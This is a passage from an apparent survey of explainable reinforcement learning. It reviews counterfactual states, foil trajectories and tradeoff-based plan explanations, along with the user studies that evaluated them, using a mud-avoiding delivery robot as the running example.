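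Everyone then took the same six-question test. Each question showed them all three planners moving the arm between the same two positions, and they had to pick out the robot's motion. For people who had received a lesson, two questions used positions from the lesson and four involved a new starting or ending position.

| Teaching | All questions | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
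| None | 2.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Correct motions only | 52.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Contrast | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

The untaught participants' 2.0% is far below the 33% that random guessing would give. They chose the natural motion in 89.9% of their answers, presumably because they wrongly expected a robot arm to move somewhat like a human one.

The correct-only group scored 50.0% on new positions, which doesn't by itself show that they could tell wrist-first from shoulder-first motion. Someone who had learned only that this robot does not move naturally could rule out the natural motion, guess between the other two, and be right half the time. Horter and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the taught groups gave, so these participants may have learned more than that.

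The contrast group had practiced that distinction. They had seen the shoulder-first motion marked as wrong seven times, and it was one of the three choices in every test question. They could have recognized it and ruled it out without forming a clear idea of how the robot moves. But variation theory predicts that comparing the two motions would make the order of the joints obvious, and a person who noticed the order would also pass the test. The contrast group also did better after seeing only half as many correct motions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add an unfamiliar alternative to the test, such as an arm that starts at the elbow, or ask people to describe the motion without giving them choices.

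The statistical evidence is modest, and Horter and colleagues call their study preliminary. They found no significant difference between the two taught groups over all six questions (p = .08), but did find one for new positions (p = .01). These values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from contrast. Two-sided tests would give about .16 and .02. The analysis of new positions also appears to treat two scores from each person as if they came from different people, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The paper seems to have swapped the sizes of the two taught groups, though this would not change the comparison. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers only with 21 people in the correct-only group and 19 in the contrast group.

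The participants were also learning a style of movement, not a reward. The wrist-first planner follows the same order wherever the arm is going, so every correct video shows the whole rule. The delivery robot's reward makes it go around one mud patch and through another, and no single run shows both. A wrong example is also harder to choose for a reward. A robot with a mud weight of −1 would drive through the wider patch just as the real robot does, so comparing them there would teach a viewer nothing. The comparison would be useful at the small patch, where the real robot goes around and the other drives through.

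## Showing the situation in which the agent would act differently

The two mud patches make a good contrast pair because a person chose the second patch carefully. A program can also search for the second example. Given a state and the robot's action in it, the program looks for the most similar state in which the robot would act differently. Researchers call this a counterfactual state. Ideally, the pair works like the contrast step of variation theory, with one visible difference that explains the change in behavior.

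The program could find two states in which the delivery robot would drive straight on instead of taking its two-step detour around the mud. In one the mud is gone, and in the other the patch is wider. Either map can be used to answer the question "Why did the robot turn here?"

Finding such maps is easy when a state consists of a few squares. But most of the research is about agents (programs that act in an environment) whose policy is a neural network that takes in whole images. Altering a few pixels can change such a network's action without meaning anything to a person, so the explanation method has to find changes that people can see and interpret.

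### Drawing a situation that never happened

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first method of this kind, for agents that play Atari video games. In one example from Space Invaders, where a ship moves sideways behind barriers and shoots at approaching aliens, the agent moves left and shoots. In the counterfactual state, one alien is missing and the agent moves right.

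The agent's own network reduces each image to 256 numbers and then turns these into a probability for each action. The method adds further networks and works in three stages:

1. **Encoding.** An encoder summarizes the image in 16 numbers. During training, another network tries to guess the agent's action probabilities from the summary, and the encoder learns to make this impossible. The summary therefore keeps the parts of the scene that have no bearing on the action. A generator learns to redraw the full image from the summary plus the action probabilities, so it has to get the missing details from the probabilities.
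2. **Search.** The program compresses the agent's 256 numbers into a code, z₀, and moves in small steps to a new code, z, that minimizes ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p). The first term is the squared distance from the original code. The second falls as p, the probability of the desired action, rises. The compression is needed because many combinations of the 256 numbers match no possible game situation.
3. **Generation.** The program converts the new code into action probabilities. The generator combines these with the original summary and draws the altered image.

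The generated images don't always show situations that are possible in the game. In the submarine game Seaquest, the generator once produced an image with two submarines, although the training images never contained more than one. When 30 people rated Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), the counterfactual images averaged 4.00, real images 4.97, and images from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93.

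Olson and colleagues then tested whether the images could help people find a faulty agent. They trained one agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from it. The two scored about equally well. Sixty non-experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent, said which one was malfunctioning and guessed which object it couldn't see. They then studied ten pairs of images per agent, noted which objects each agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a tally of their notes and answered again. Half of them saw generated images, while the rest saw the closest real match among 25 million recorded frames in which the agent had acted differently.

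| Altered images | Picked the faulty agent before | Picked it after | Named the hidden object after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Closest recorded | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the hidden object before seeing the pairs, and a random guess at both the agent and the object would be right 12.5% of the time. The paper states at one point that both kinds of image significantly helped people pick the faulty agent, but its counts show that fewer people picked it after seeing the recorded images. The recorded images were perfectly realistic, but they often differed from the original in many ways at once, and some came from a restarted game.

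The study had no group that only looked at the videos again. The tally may also have helped, and some participants said it did. But people who saw recorded images also got a tally, so it can't explain the improvement by itself.

### Translating an image from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) simplified the task by treating it as image translation. Existing programs can turn a picture of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. Huber and colleagues sorted game images by the action the agent took in each, then trained a generator to turn an image from one group into one that would belong to another.

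The generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones and to predict the agent's action. A translated image should pass as real, and the discriminator should assign it to the desired action. Translating it back should also restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only recorded images and actions, with no access to the agent's internals. The recordings need some preparation, however. Without steps such as removing duplicates and balancing the number of images per action, the success rate for one agent fell from 59% to 45%.

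A finished image succeeds if it makes the agent take the intended action. Across five agents, 46% to 70% of Huber and colleagues' images succeeded, compared with 17% to 28% for the earlier method. The test may be a little harsh, because the agents normally see four successive frames, but the researchers gave them one altered frame repeated four times.

Two of those five were the Space Invaders agents from the earlier study, for which the earlier method succeeded with only 17% and 18% of its images. So the people who found the faulty agent probably did not learn when it would change its action. In the pairs generated for that agent, the ship never moved, so a viewer could more easily work out the flaw by noticing which object always stayed the same.

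Huber and colleagues set a harder task, using three agents that played Pacman for different rewards. One earned the usual game points, which are highest for eating ghosts while they are blue and vulnerable. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. Participants saw five situations per agent and selected the objects that mattered most to that agent's strategy. This is close to asking them which reward feature has the largest weight.

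People who saw no counterfactual states averaged 0.80 out of 3 points, compared with 1.18 for those who saw images from the earlier method and 1.65 for those who saw translated images. The last group did significantly better than each of the others, but still missed almost half the points. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the translated images. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactual states, which could remove inattentive people only from the two groups that were shown them. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers kept 30, 28 and 23, respectively.

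Participants also chose which agent should play for them if they wanted to score points or to survive, and counterfactual states made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that this task also requires knowledge of Pacman, since the agent that survives longest does not necessarily score the most. Neither the earlier method's counterfactual states nor the translated images raised satisfaction with the explanations. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.77 without counterfactual states and 3.20 with those from the earlier method. Some participants complained about visual glitches.

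### Close, realistic and reachable

A counterfactual state has to change the agent's action, look realistic and stay close to the original. Closeness can mean that few features change or that the total change is small. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people learned more in an abstract task from the closest counterfactuals than from the most plausible ones. But people don't always prefer the closest one. In a 20-person pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants preferred it in about 64% of cases.

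In sequential tasks, two states can look almost the same but be many actions apart. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two very similar chess positions, where no series of legal moves leads from the first to the second. If a player in the first position asked when a certain move would be best, showing them the second would not help, because they could not reach it.

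Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search through sequences of actions that start from the original state. They score each sequence on three costs:

- **Reachability** is the number of actions in the sequence.
- **Fidelity** measures how unlikely the agent would be to take those actions. An explanation might point out that the agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key. This is misleading if the agent always picks up the blue one.
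- **Stochastic uncertainty** is the chance that the agent will not take the desired action at the end of the sequence, because something else has changed in the meantime.

The program adds up the three costs with adjustable weights. It builds a tree of possible sequences, concentrating on the promising branches, and discards every end state in which the agent wouldn't take the desired action. It then returns the remaining state with the lowest total cost.

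Any state this search finds is guaranteed to change the agent's action and obey the rules of the environment, but sometimes the search finds nothing. In a small grid game, it returned a state for about 75% of requests. In 80 of the 123 failures, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action anyway.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared the approaches on a more practical task, moving bicycles between five rental stations. The translation method needed many hours of training but then produced each state in under a millisecond. Only 82% of its states were plausible. In a plausible state, for example, no station holds more bicycles than it has room for. The original tree search and two faster variants needed no training and produced only plausible states, but each state took between 35 and 191 seconds.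 One variant goes back a few steps and looks for a different past that would have led to another decision. The researchers did not test any of the explanations on people.

Requiring that the agent's actions can lead to the counterfactual situation helps someone who wants a different result from the agent, but it can rule out the best examples for teaching a reward. The delivery robot has no action that widens a mud patch, so a search through its actions would never find the wider patch.

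Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, allow unreachable states. They describe each state by a few features and measure how far each feature has changed. Starting from the original state, their program checks every state one change away, then continues outward from those in which the action stays the same. It finds the smallest changes that flip the action and maps the connected region in which the action stays the same. For a simulated taxi picking up a passenger, that region held three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. For a taxi driving south toward a passenger, it held 125. Such a region shows a learner which changes don't affect the action, though Elashkin and Grumberg did not test this with people either.

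These methods explain single actions, but the delivery robot's detour is a whole plan. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) look for the smallest change to a planning problem that would allow a plan with some desired property. For the robot, that property could be "reaches the destination in four steps without touching mud", and one such change would be removing the mud.

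### What the switch reveals about the reward

Both altered maps from the beginning of this section are valid counterfactual states, but a learner gets much more information from the one with the wider mud patch. When the mud disappears and the robot drives straight on, the learner learns only that the robot takes no unnecessary steps, which the original detour already showed. The wider patch gives the learner an upper limit on the mud penalty. The criteria above would not favor the wider patch for this reason, because they don't measure what a learner could infer about the reward.

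Even with the wider patch, several rewards remain possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyzes this kind of ambiguity for several sources of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons between paths, and works out how much ambiguity is acceptable for different uses of a reward.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested what people knew about an agent's actions and its preferences. Participants watched two agents that had to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five board with trees and walls in the way. The agents had different reward functions. One took longer routes and walked around walls to keep its penalties low, while the other chopped through walls to finish sooner. For each agent, participants saw ten situations with two counterfactual states each, then predicted its action in ten further situations. Of the participants who passed the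 attention checks, 63 saw states from the tree search and 58 saw states from the translation method.

The tree-search group predicted 76.2% of the actions correctly and the other group 70.9%, a significant difference of about half a question in ten. Everyone then chose which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. The tree-search group chose correctly 53.2% of the time and the other group 58.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the kind of state that helped people more in predicting actions did not help them more in recognizing what each agent valued. The study had no group without counterfactual states, so it can't show whether either kind was better than ordinary examples.

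This result fits with the Pacman study if counterfactual states mainly help people see which features matter. Each Pacman agent pursued or avoided one kind of object, so people only had to identify that object. The dragon agents faced the same walls and distances but differed in how they traded one against the other. The bicycle agent would be harder still, because its reward subtracts 100 points for each missing bicycle and 0.01 for each one it moves, which makes avoiding a shortage of one bicycle worth moving up to 10,000. An operator could see many situations in which the agent would choose another station and still not suspect a ratio like that.

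The evidence for counterfactual states is stronger when people want to know what in the surroundings caused a failure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer the state before an action from the action and its result. Their 70 participants saw a video and snapshots of a simulated robot failing to make coffee after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Of these, 37 also saw generated images of the situation in which the robot would have acted correctly. Those 37 identified the cause in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for the others and about 6% for guessing.

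The researchers trained each robot in a single unchanging environment so that any change would confuse it. The generated images therefore probably resembled the scene before the tampering, and people could find the cause by comparing two pictures. Finding the cause would be harder with a robot that copes with many environments.

Words can specify the point at which a robot's behaviour changes more exactly than a pair of pictures can. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), a robot running a memory exercise ends the task because it estimates the user's frustration at 0.8. According to the explanation, it would have repeated the sequence if the estimate had been 0.7 or lower. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be "If the detour had added four steps or more, the robot would have driven through the mud." The learner can use this rule for one mud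 patch, but it fails if the detour also passes a recharging station. To predict that case, the learner has to know how the robot scores both the detour and the path through the mud.

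## Showing what would have followed from another action or policy

Another way to explain the delivery robot's detour is to keep the map the same and show where a different route would have led. Both runs begin in the same state, so every difference between them comes from what the robot does next. Researchers call the alternative a foil, and the explanation depends heavily on who or what chooses it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative one.

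### Two routes from one square

Suppose the robot stands in front of the small mud patch, four steps from its destination. It steps aside and goes around. A program can instead force it forward into the mud and then let it continue, which produces the direct route.

| | Mud crossed | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's detour | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Direct route | 1 | 4 | −7 |

The counts of mud and steps again imply that mud is at least as bad as two steps. An ideal IRL learner can work this out without seeing the direct route, but people might not think of that route or might misjudge its length.

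Even an ideal learner learns something new from the rewards. Six steps lose 6 points, so each step loses 1. The direct route loses 7 points, 4 of them for its four steps, so the mud penalty is 3. The learner now knows the exact penalty instead of only a lower limit. But most of the methods below show only behavior or describe it in words.

When people aren't shown the rewards, a foil is most informative if it scores almost as well as the robot's own route. The direct route scores only one point less, so people can learn a lot about the penalty for mud from the robot's refusal to take it. If the foil had the robot circle on dry ground for twenty steps before taking the detour, it would score far worse, and people would learn only that steps are penalized.

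### The agent's second choice

The agent's second-best action is an obvious candidate for a near tie. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses it in a method called COViz. At each moment of a simulated run, the program saves the situation, forces the agent to take its second-best action once, then lets it return to its own policy. The program records seven steps in all before restoring the saved situation. In the finished video, a red rectangle moves away from the real car to show where the car would have gone.

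Amitai and colleagues trained three simulated highway cars that earned different amounts of reward for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the rightmost lane. Participants saw four moments for each car and judged which of two things, such as speed or changing lanes, had higher priority for the car. This comes close to asking them for the order of the reward weights. The explanations were COViz videos, bars showing the car's estimate of how much reward of each kind its action would bring, or both. Each participant saw one of these three types in the first study and all three in the second.

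| What participants saw | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips of the car | 31% | n/a |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars together | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than anything else in both studies. The evidence for the videos alone is weak, because the paper reports no test of them against ordinary clips. It describes each explanation alone as better than guessing, but 42% would be worse than guessing if each question had only two answers.

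The delivery robot example suggests why the combination helped. A video shows how much mud and how many steps each route contains, and the bars show how many points each feature adds or subtracts. A viewer with both can divide each feature's points by its amount to get its weight. But the video may not explain all of the improvement, because the combined version showed bars for both the chosen and the alternative action, while the bars-only version showed them only for the chosen action. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants liked the combination least, and 28 liked the videos most.

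An agent can often undo the effect of a single forced action. When Amitai and colleagues tried picking the moments with the largest gap in value between the best and second-best actions, the cars returned to their original paths so quickly that the two runs looked almost identical. The second-best action can also be as good as the best. If the delivery robot could pass the mud equally quickly on the left or the right, its second choice would mirror its first. Both routes would have the same feature counts, so comparing them would teach people nothing about the reward.

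COViz also needs a short list of possible actions, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* points out. If a car can choose any steering angle, the second-best action might be a fraction of a degree from the best. The paper instead uses optimization to find an alternative sequence of actions close to the original.

### An alternative the person asks about

Someone who asks "Why didn't you drive straight through?" has already specified the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, recommends ensuring that the foil matches what the user expected, for example by having the user specify it.

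Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, proposed a way to turn such a question into a complete policy. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program computes

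Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q_t is the agent's expected total reward for taking action a in state s. Q_I is a bonus for the actions the user asked about, just large enough to make the agent choose them, and Q_f determines the foil policy. The program learns the bonus from extra rewards multiplied by e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state. This factor is 0.37 at a distance of σ and almost zero at 3σ. So the foil policy follows the user's suggestion at first, then gradually returns to the agent's usual behavior.

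The program simulates both policies and translates the results into named events, such as falling into a trap. It then fills a sentence template with the events that occur under only one policy. For the delivery robot, such a list could easily lead the user to conclude wrongly that the robot always avoids mud. Both routes contain steps, so the list would mention the mud but not the two extra steps, unless the designers had defined "a longer trip" as an event.

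Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them more. People tended to favor explanations of the whole policy over explanations of a single action, and explanations that gave plenty of information. Participants did not have to predict what the agent would do. The researchers note that the grid was so simple that explaining a single action may have seemed trivial.

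Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested predictions. Their program simulates the agent's path and the path the user proposes. Networks trained alongside the agent estimate how strongly each source of reward influences each path. The user then reads, for example, that going down would take the agent near dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer.

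In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on three maps with colored shapes. The researchers chose the dangerous shape only after the first prediction, so that everyone got it wrong and had something to learn. Of the people who read the text explanations, 85.7% got both remaining maps right, compared with 55% of those who saw only the correct answers. The figure was 63.2% for people who saw a heat map of expected reward and 66.7% for those who saw a comparison of the two paths' average values. Only the difference between 85.7% and 55% was statistically significant. Participants had to learn only which shape to avoid, and they could read that in the text. A tradeoff between mud and distance would be harder to explain in one sentence.

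More recent systems accept looser requests. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets a user ask about a different action, a style such as "more conservative", or a different controller, such as one that only switches between two settings. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, studied a system that steers ships away from collisions. Their foil is the best-scoring route that fits a short description, such as "turn to port" or "reduce speed". This choice is sensible because a robot's rejection of even the best route through mud is evidence about how it weighs mud, whereas it could reject a needlessly long route for its length alone. In an exploratory study, four experienced officers found the comparisons most valuable when several ships were involved, though the explanations could add to their workload. The researchers chose the descriptions, so the study doesn't show which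 foils the officers would have asked for.

### How far to follow the alternative

The delivery robot's direct route takes four steps, and the detour takes six. A clip that stopped after four steps would show the mud but not how much longer the detour takes. A much longer clip could include other mud patches and charging stations, and the viewer would no longer know which differences came from the first decision. Amitai and colleagues describe the same problem in the highway environment, where they settled on seven steps.

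The length of the runs also affects which comparisons people see. COViz picks the most important moments by comparing the values of the last states the two runs reach, and a state's value counts only future rewards. After six steps, both of the delivery robot's routes have ended at the destination, so the difference would be zero and COViz would skip a comparison that reveals the penalty for mud. This measure makes more sense on a highway with no destination, where a car's lane and speed affect its reward for some time.

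Long alternative sequences of actions can be difficult to follow. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes in a highway simulation, along with different sequences of actions that would have prevented them. These sequences did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures any better than explanations without usable advice. The researchers note that participants had to connect many states and actions to the outcome, whereas earlier studies had shown one state at a time.

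Sometimes the alternative is better than what the agent did. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) compares two ways of choosing which run to explain, using Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed arm that must swing itself upward. Every alternative to the run picked by a new measure of importance took longer than the original, while several alternatives to the run picked by an older measure were shorter. A viewer who assumed that the agent always acts optimally would draw false conclusions from the second run. Showing only runs that no alternative beats avoids this confusion, but it hides the agent's mistakes from anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent.

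### Two policies from the same state

A foil can also come from another robot or an earlier version of the same one. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed disagreement summaries for choosing between two agents. One agent controls a simulated run, and at every state the program checks what the other would do. If their actions differ, the second agent takes control for a few steps (five in the game Frogger and ten on the highway) before the program returns it to the first agent's path. The agents then swap roles. Given two delivery robots with mud weights of −3 and −1, the program would find the small mud patch, where their routes diverge, without anyone designing the situation.

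Many disagreements don't matter. For example, two cars that pass a truck on different sides may soon be back in the same place. The program therefore ranks disagreements by where the agents end up, scoring each end state by both agents' estimates of its value. A disagreement ranks highly if both agents assign a high value to one end state and a low value to the other. The viewer sees the top five as short videos with both agents on the same screen. Booth and colleagues single out this display as making the agents easier to compare than clips chosen separately for each one.

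In the first experiment, 74 people tried to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a road and a river. The best of the three agents averaged about 110,000 points, and the others 50,000 and 55,000. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreements between the two agents chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw each agent's most important moments separately. One unlucky clip may have hurt the separate summaries. It showed the best agent jumping back and forth between logs, and participants called that agent indecisive.

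The second experiment was closer to teaching a reward. Amitai and Amir asked 45 people which of two highway cars showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance, and took the right answers from the cars' reward functions. Disagreement summaries led to significantly better answers for only one of the two pairs of cars. Amitai and Amir attribute most of that difference to chance, because the separate clips of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. So the method seems to help people see which agent performs better, but there is less evidence that it helps them see what each agent is rewarded for.

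*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares explanations that describe a policy by its differences from a known one with explanations that describe it completely. Complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. A contrastive explanation leaves out what the two policies share, but the reader has to keep the known policy in mind.

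*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for comparing policies. In the study, 280 participants corrected an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava. The program then proposed a new policy that fit the corrections, which participants had to accept or reject. One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison.

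When the new policy was worse across a set of 18 boards, people who had seen the most revealing board judged it correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who had seen the familiar board were right only 42.0% of the time, worse than guessing. The familiar board was better for judging whether a helpful update had improved behavior on that board (89.8% against 77.7%). The gap for harmful updates is large, but the test statistics are too large for an analysis with one score per person. The researchers apparently treated repeated decisions by the same person as independent, which overstates the certainty.

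However, Solomon and colleagues had told participants how many points each ball, lava tile and step was worth. Participants therefore did not have to infer the reward and learned only which policy earned more points.

### Taking the agent somewhere unfamiliar

A program can also interrupt an agent's run, move it somewhere it would not normally go, and let it continue under its own policy. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* to show how an agent behaves outside its training conditions. They trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid. At a random moment during a run, a second policy took control, walked the agent to a random reachable square, and handed control back. Each participant watched ten videos of what the agent did next.

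Participants then saw the agent in a different room, where it usually failed, and picked its actual behavior from three videos. Those who had watched the agent in unfamiliar places were right 36.4% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Those who had seen ordinary runs were right 4% of the time, and those who had seen the moments when the agent was most certain of its action were right 14.6% of the time. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded, so these two groups had probably assumed that success in one room would carry over to the next. Each group had only ten people. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed, and the three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference.

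Showing the agent from unfamiliar starting points corrected a misleading impression but didn't help people much in predicting what the agent would do. The failures came from gaps in training, so a viewer who took them for deliberate choices would learn something false about the agent's reward. The technique would be safer with an optimal robot, since every new starting point would produce another valid demonstration.

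### Showing the reward of each path

The methods so far explain agents. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead explains the reward function when a neural network has learned it and nobody can read off the weights. The user sees two short paths from the same state and the average reward per step that the network gives each. If a car scores 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving toward the next lane, the user can guess that the network penalizes swerving.

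Average reward per step can mislead when paths differ in length. The delivery robot drives through the wider mud patch because this loses 7 points in four steps, while the detour loses 8 points in eight steps. But the average is −1.75 per step through the mud and −1 on the detour, which makes the robot's choice look worse. Wehner and colleagues' algorithms avoid this by cutting the original path to the length of the alternative.

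They tried two ways of generating alternatives. One makes the agent deviate three times and then continue with its usual policy. The other searches through possible sequences of actions for the pair with the highest quality score, which combines six criteria:

- The two paths should receive different rewards.
- They should otherwise be similar.
- The pair should differ from those the user has already seen.
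- It should start at a moment when the agent strongly favors some actions over others.
- The alternative should earn a high reward, so that it looks like something the agent might do.
- Both paths should be short.

The researchers tested the pairs on a second neural network in place of a person. It learned from 800 pairs about an agent rescuing people from a burning building, then predicted the rewards of new paths. It received each path as 46 measurements, such as the number of people saved. Its predictions were best after training on pairs from the search and worst after training on random pairs, but their correlation with the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so they accounted for no more than about 36% of the variation.

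A large difference in reward was the criterion most closely associated with better learning. Near ties are still useful when a learner has to infer the rewards from the agent's choice, but here the learner saw the rewards. Giving more weight to short paths made little difference to the network, but Wehner and colleagues warn that this may not hold for people, who can compare only a few features at once. The search already favored very short paths, averaging 2.76 steps, which is too few for the delivery robot to get around the mud.

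## Explaining a plan by the tradeoffs against its alternatives

One sentence can explain why the delivery robot goes around the small mud patch: driving straight through would save two steps, but the saving isn't worth crossing the mud. Someone who only watches the two routes has to spot and count these differences. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, describe a program that finds the alternatives, counts the differences and writes the explanations. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of acting when outcomes are uncertain. They had introduced this kind of explanation two years earlier, in *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, and the later paper adds a full procedure for finding alternatives and an experiment with people. Its explanations compare complete plans, not the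 results of one forced action.

### Finding alternatives by replanning

Sukkerd and colleagues' robot carries packages through a building. It tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of areas where it would disturb people. The planner combines these objectives into a single cost and chooses the plan that minimizes it:

cost = k₁ × minutes + k₂ × expected collisions + k₃ × intrusion

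The k's are reward weights with the signs reversed, since a lower cost means a higher reward. Intrusion has no natural unit, so the designers assign penalties to kinds of areas, such as private and semi-private ones. People wouldn't know what a total penalty of 7 meant, so the explanation counts the places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive".

A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The program compares the robot's plan only with other Pareto-optimal plans. People would learn nothing about the robot's weights from a comparison with a plan that was slower, riskier and more intrusive, because a robot with any positive weights would reject that plan.

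The program finds the alternatives by planning again under a constraint:

1. It picks one objective, such as travel time, and sets a target that improves on the robot's plan by some minimum amount.
2. It reduces the weight on that objective to a small value and keeps the other weights as they are.
3. It finds the plan with the lowest cost among those that meet the target.
4. It repeats this for each of the other objectives. If no plan can improve on one of them, the explanation states that the robot's plan already achieves the best possible value.

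The target ensures the new plan is faster, and the other weights keep it from being riskier or more intrusive than necessary. The small weight left on travel time breaks ties in favor of the faster plan.

Standard methods for solving such constrained problems can produce plans that randomize, for example by turning left on 30% of trips. Sukkerd and colleagues add yes-or-no variables that force the plan to use a single action in each state. The resulting plans are easier to describe and make more sense for a trip the robot will take only once.

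The designer still has to choose the minimum improvement. If it is very small, the alternative may be almost identical to the robot's plan, and people may not see what the robot gave up. If it is too large, there may be no plan that achieves it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest treating the minimum as a soft constraint, so the program can fall short of it at a penalty but must still improve on the robot's plan.

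### A worked example

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each minute, 20 for each expected collision and 2 for each semi-private area it enters. It can choose among five routes.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Semi-private areas | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor at full speed | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 16 |
| Storeroom | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 19 |
| Corridor at half speed | 15 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Lobby | 13 | 0.2 | 0 | 17 |
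| Workshop | 12 | 0.6 | 1 | 26 |

The robot takes the corridor at full speed. The workshop is slower and riskier than that route and no less intrusive, so it isn't Pareto-optimal, and the program will never output it. The other four routes are all Pareto-optimal. The program finds the storeroom when it requires a trip of at most 8 minutes, the corridor at half speed when it requires fewer collisions, and the lobby when it requires less intrusion.

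Sukkerd and colleagues' program fills in a sentence template with the gains and losses. For this robot, the explanation would read roughly as follows:

> I expect this route to take 10 minutes, with 0.2 collisions on average, and to be somewhat intrusive in one place. I decided against going through the storeroom because arriving 5 minutes sooner is not worth the 0.4 additional collisions I would expect. Driving at half speed would avoid collisions but take 5 minutes longer, and going through the lobby would avoid disturbing anyone but take 3 minutes longer. Neither improvement is worth the extra time.

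The explanation does not give the weights, although a designer could tell people what they are. An ideal IRL learner can still narrow them down. The robot won't accept 0.4 more collisions to save 5 minutes, so a collision must be at least as bad as 12.5 extra minutes. It also won't spend 5 minutes to avoid 0.2 collisions, so a collision is at most as bad as 25 minutes. The true value is 20. Entering a semi-private area is at most as bad as 3 minutes, and the true value is 2.

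With these limits, a learner can predict some of the robot's choices in other buildings. If a shortcut saves 12 minutes and adds 0.4 collisions, the robot will take it, because 0.4 collisions are at most as bad as 10 minutes. If the shortcut saves only 6 minutes, the learner can't predict the choice. The robot will refuse the shortcut because it considers 0.4 collisions as bad as 8 minutes, but a robot that considered one collision as bad as 13 minutes would give the same explanation and accept it.

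The program does not choose alternatives based on how much they reveal about the weights. For example, a shortcut that saved 5 minutes and added only 0.26 collisions would have raised the lower limit from 12.5 to about 19 minutes per collision. Sukkerd and colleagues designed the method to explain one plan, but people might need explanations of several plans before they could reliably predict the robot's behavior.

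### Could people tell whether a plan suited them?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations with online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for every second of travel, and had to treat these as their own priorities. They then saw three building maps, each with a route the robot proposed. They judged whether each route was the best available at those prices and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

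In half of the scenarios, the robot planned with the participant's prices, so the right answer was that its route was the best. In the other half, it planned with random weights that did not match the prices, and the right answer was that a better route existed. There were 16 price lists with three scenarios each, making 48 different questions.

Everyone saw the proposed route on the map, along with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw the explanations, which presented one to three alternatives. To check that participants understood the task, the researchers asked them to calculate the total price of each proposed route and included an extra scenario with an easy answer. They recruited 106 people and excluded seven who failed these checks, leaving 49 without explanations and 50 with them.

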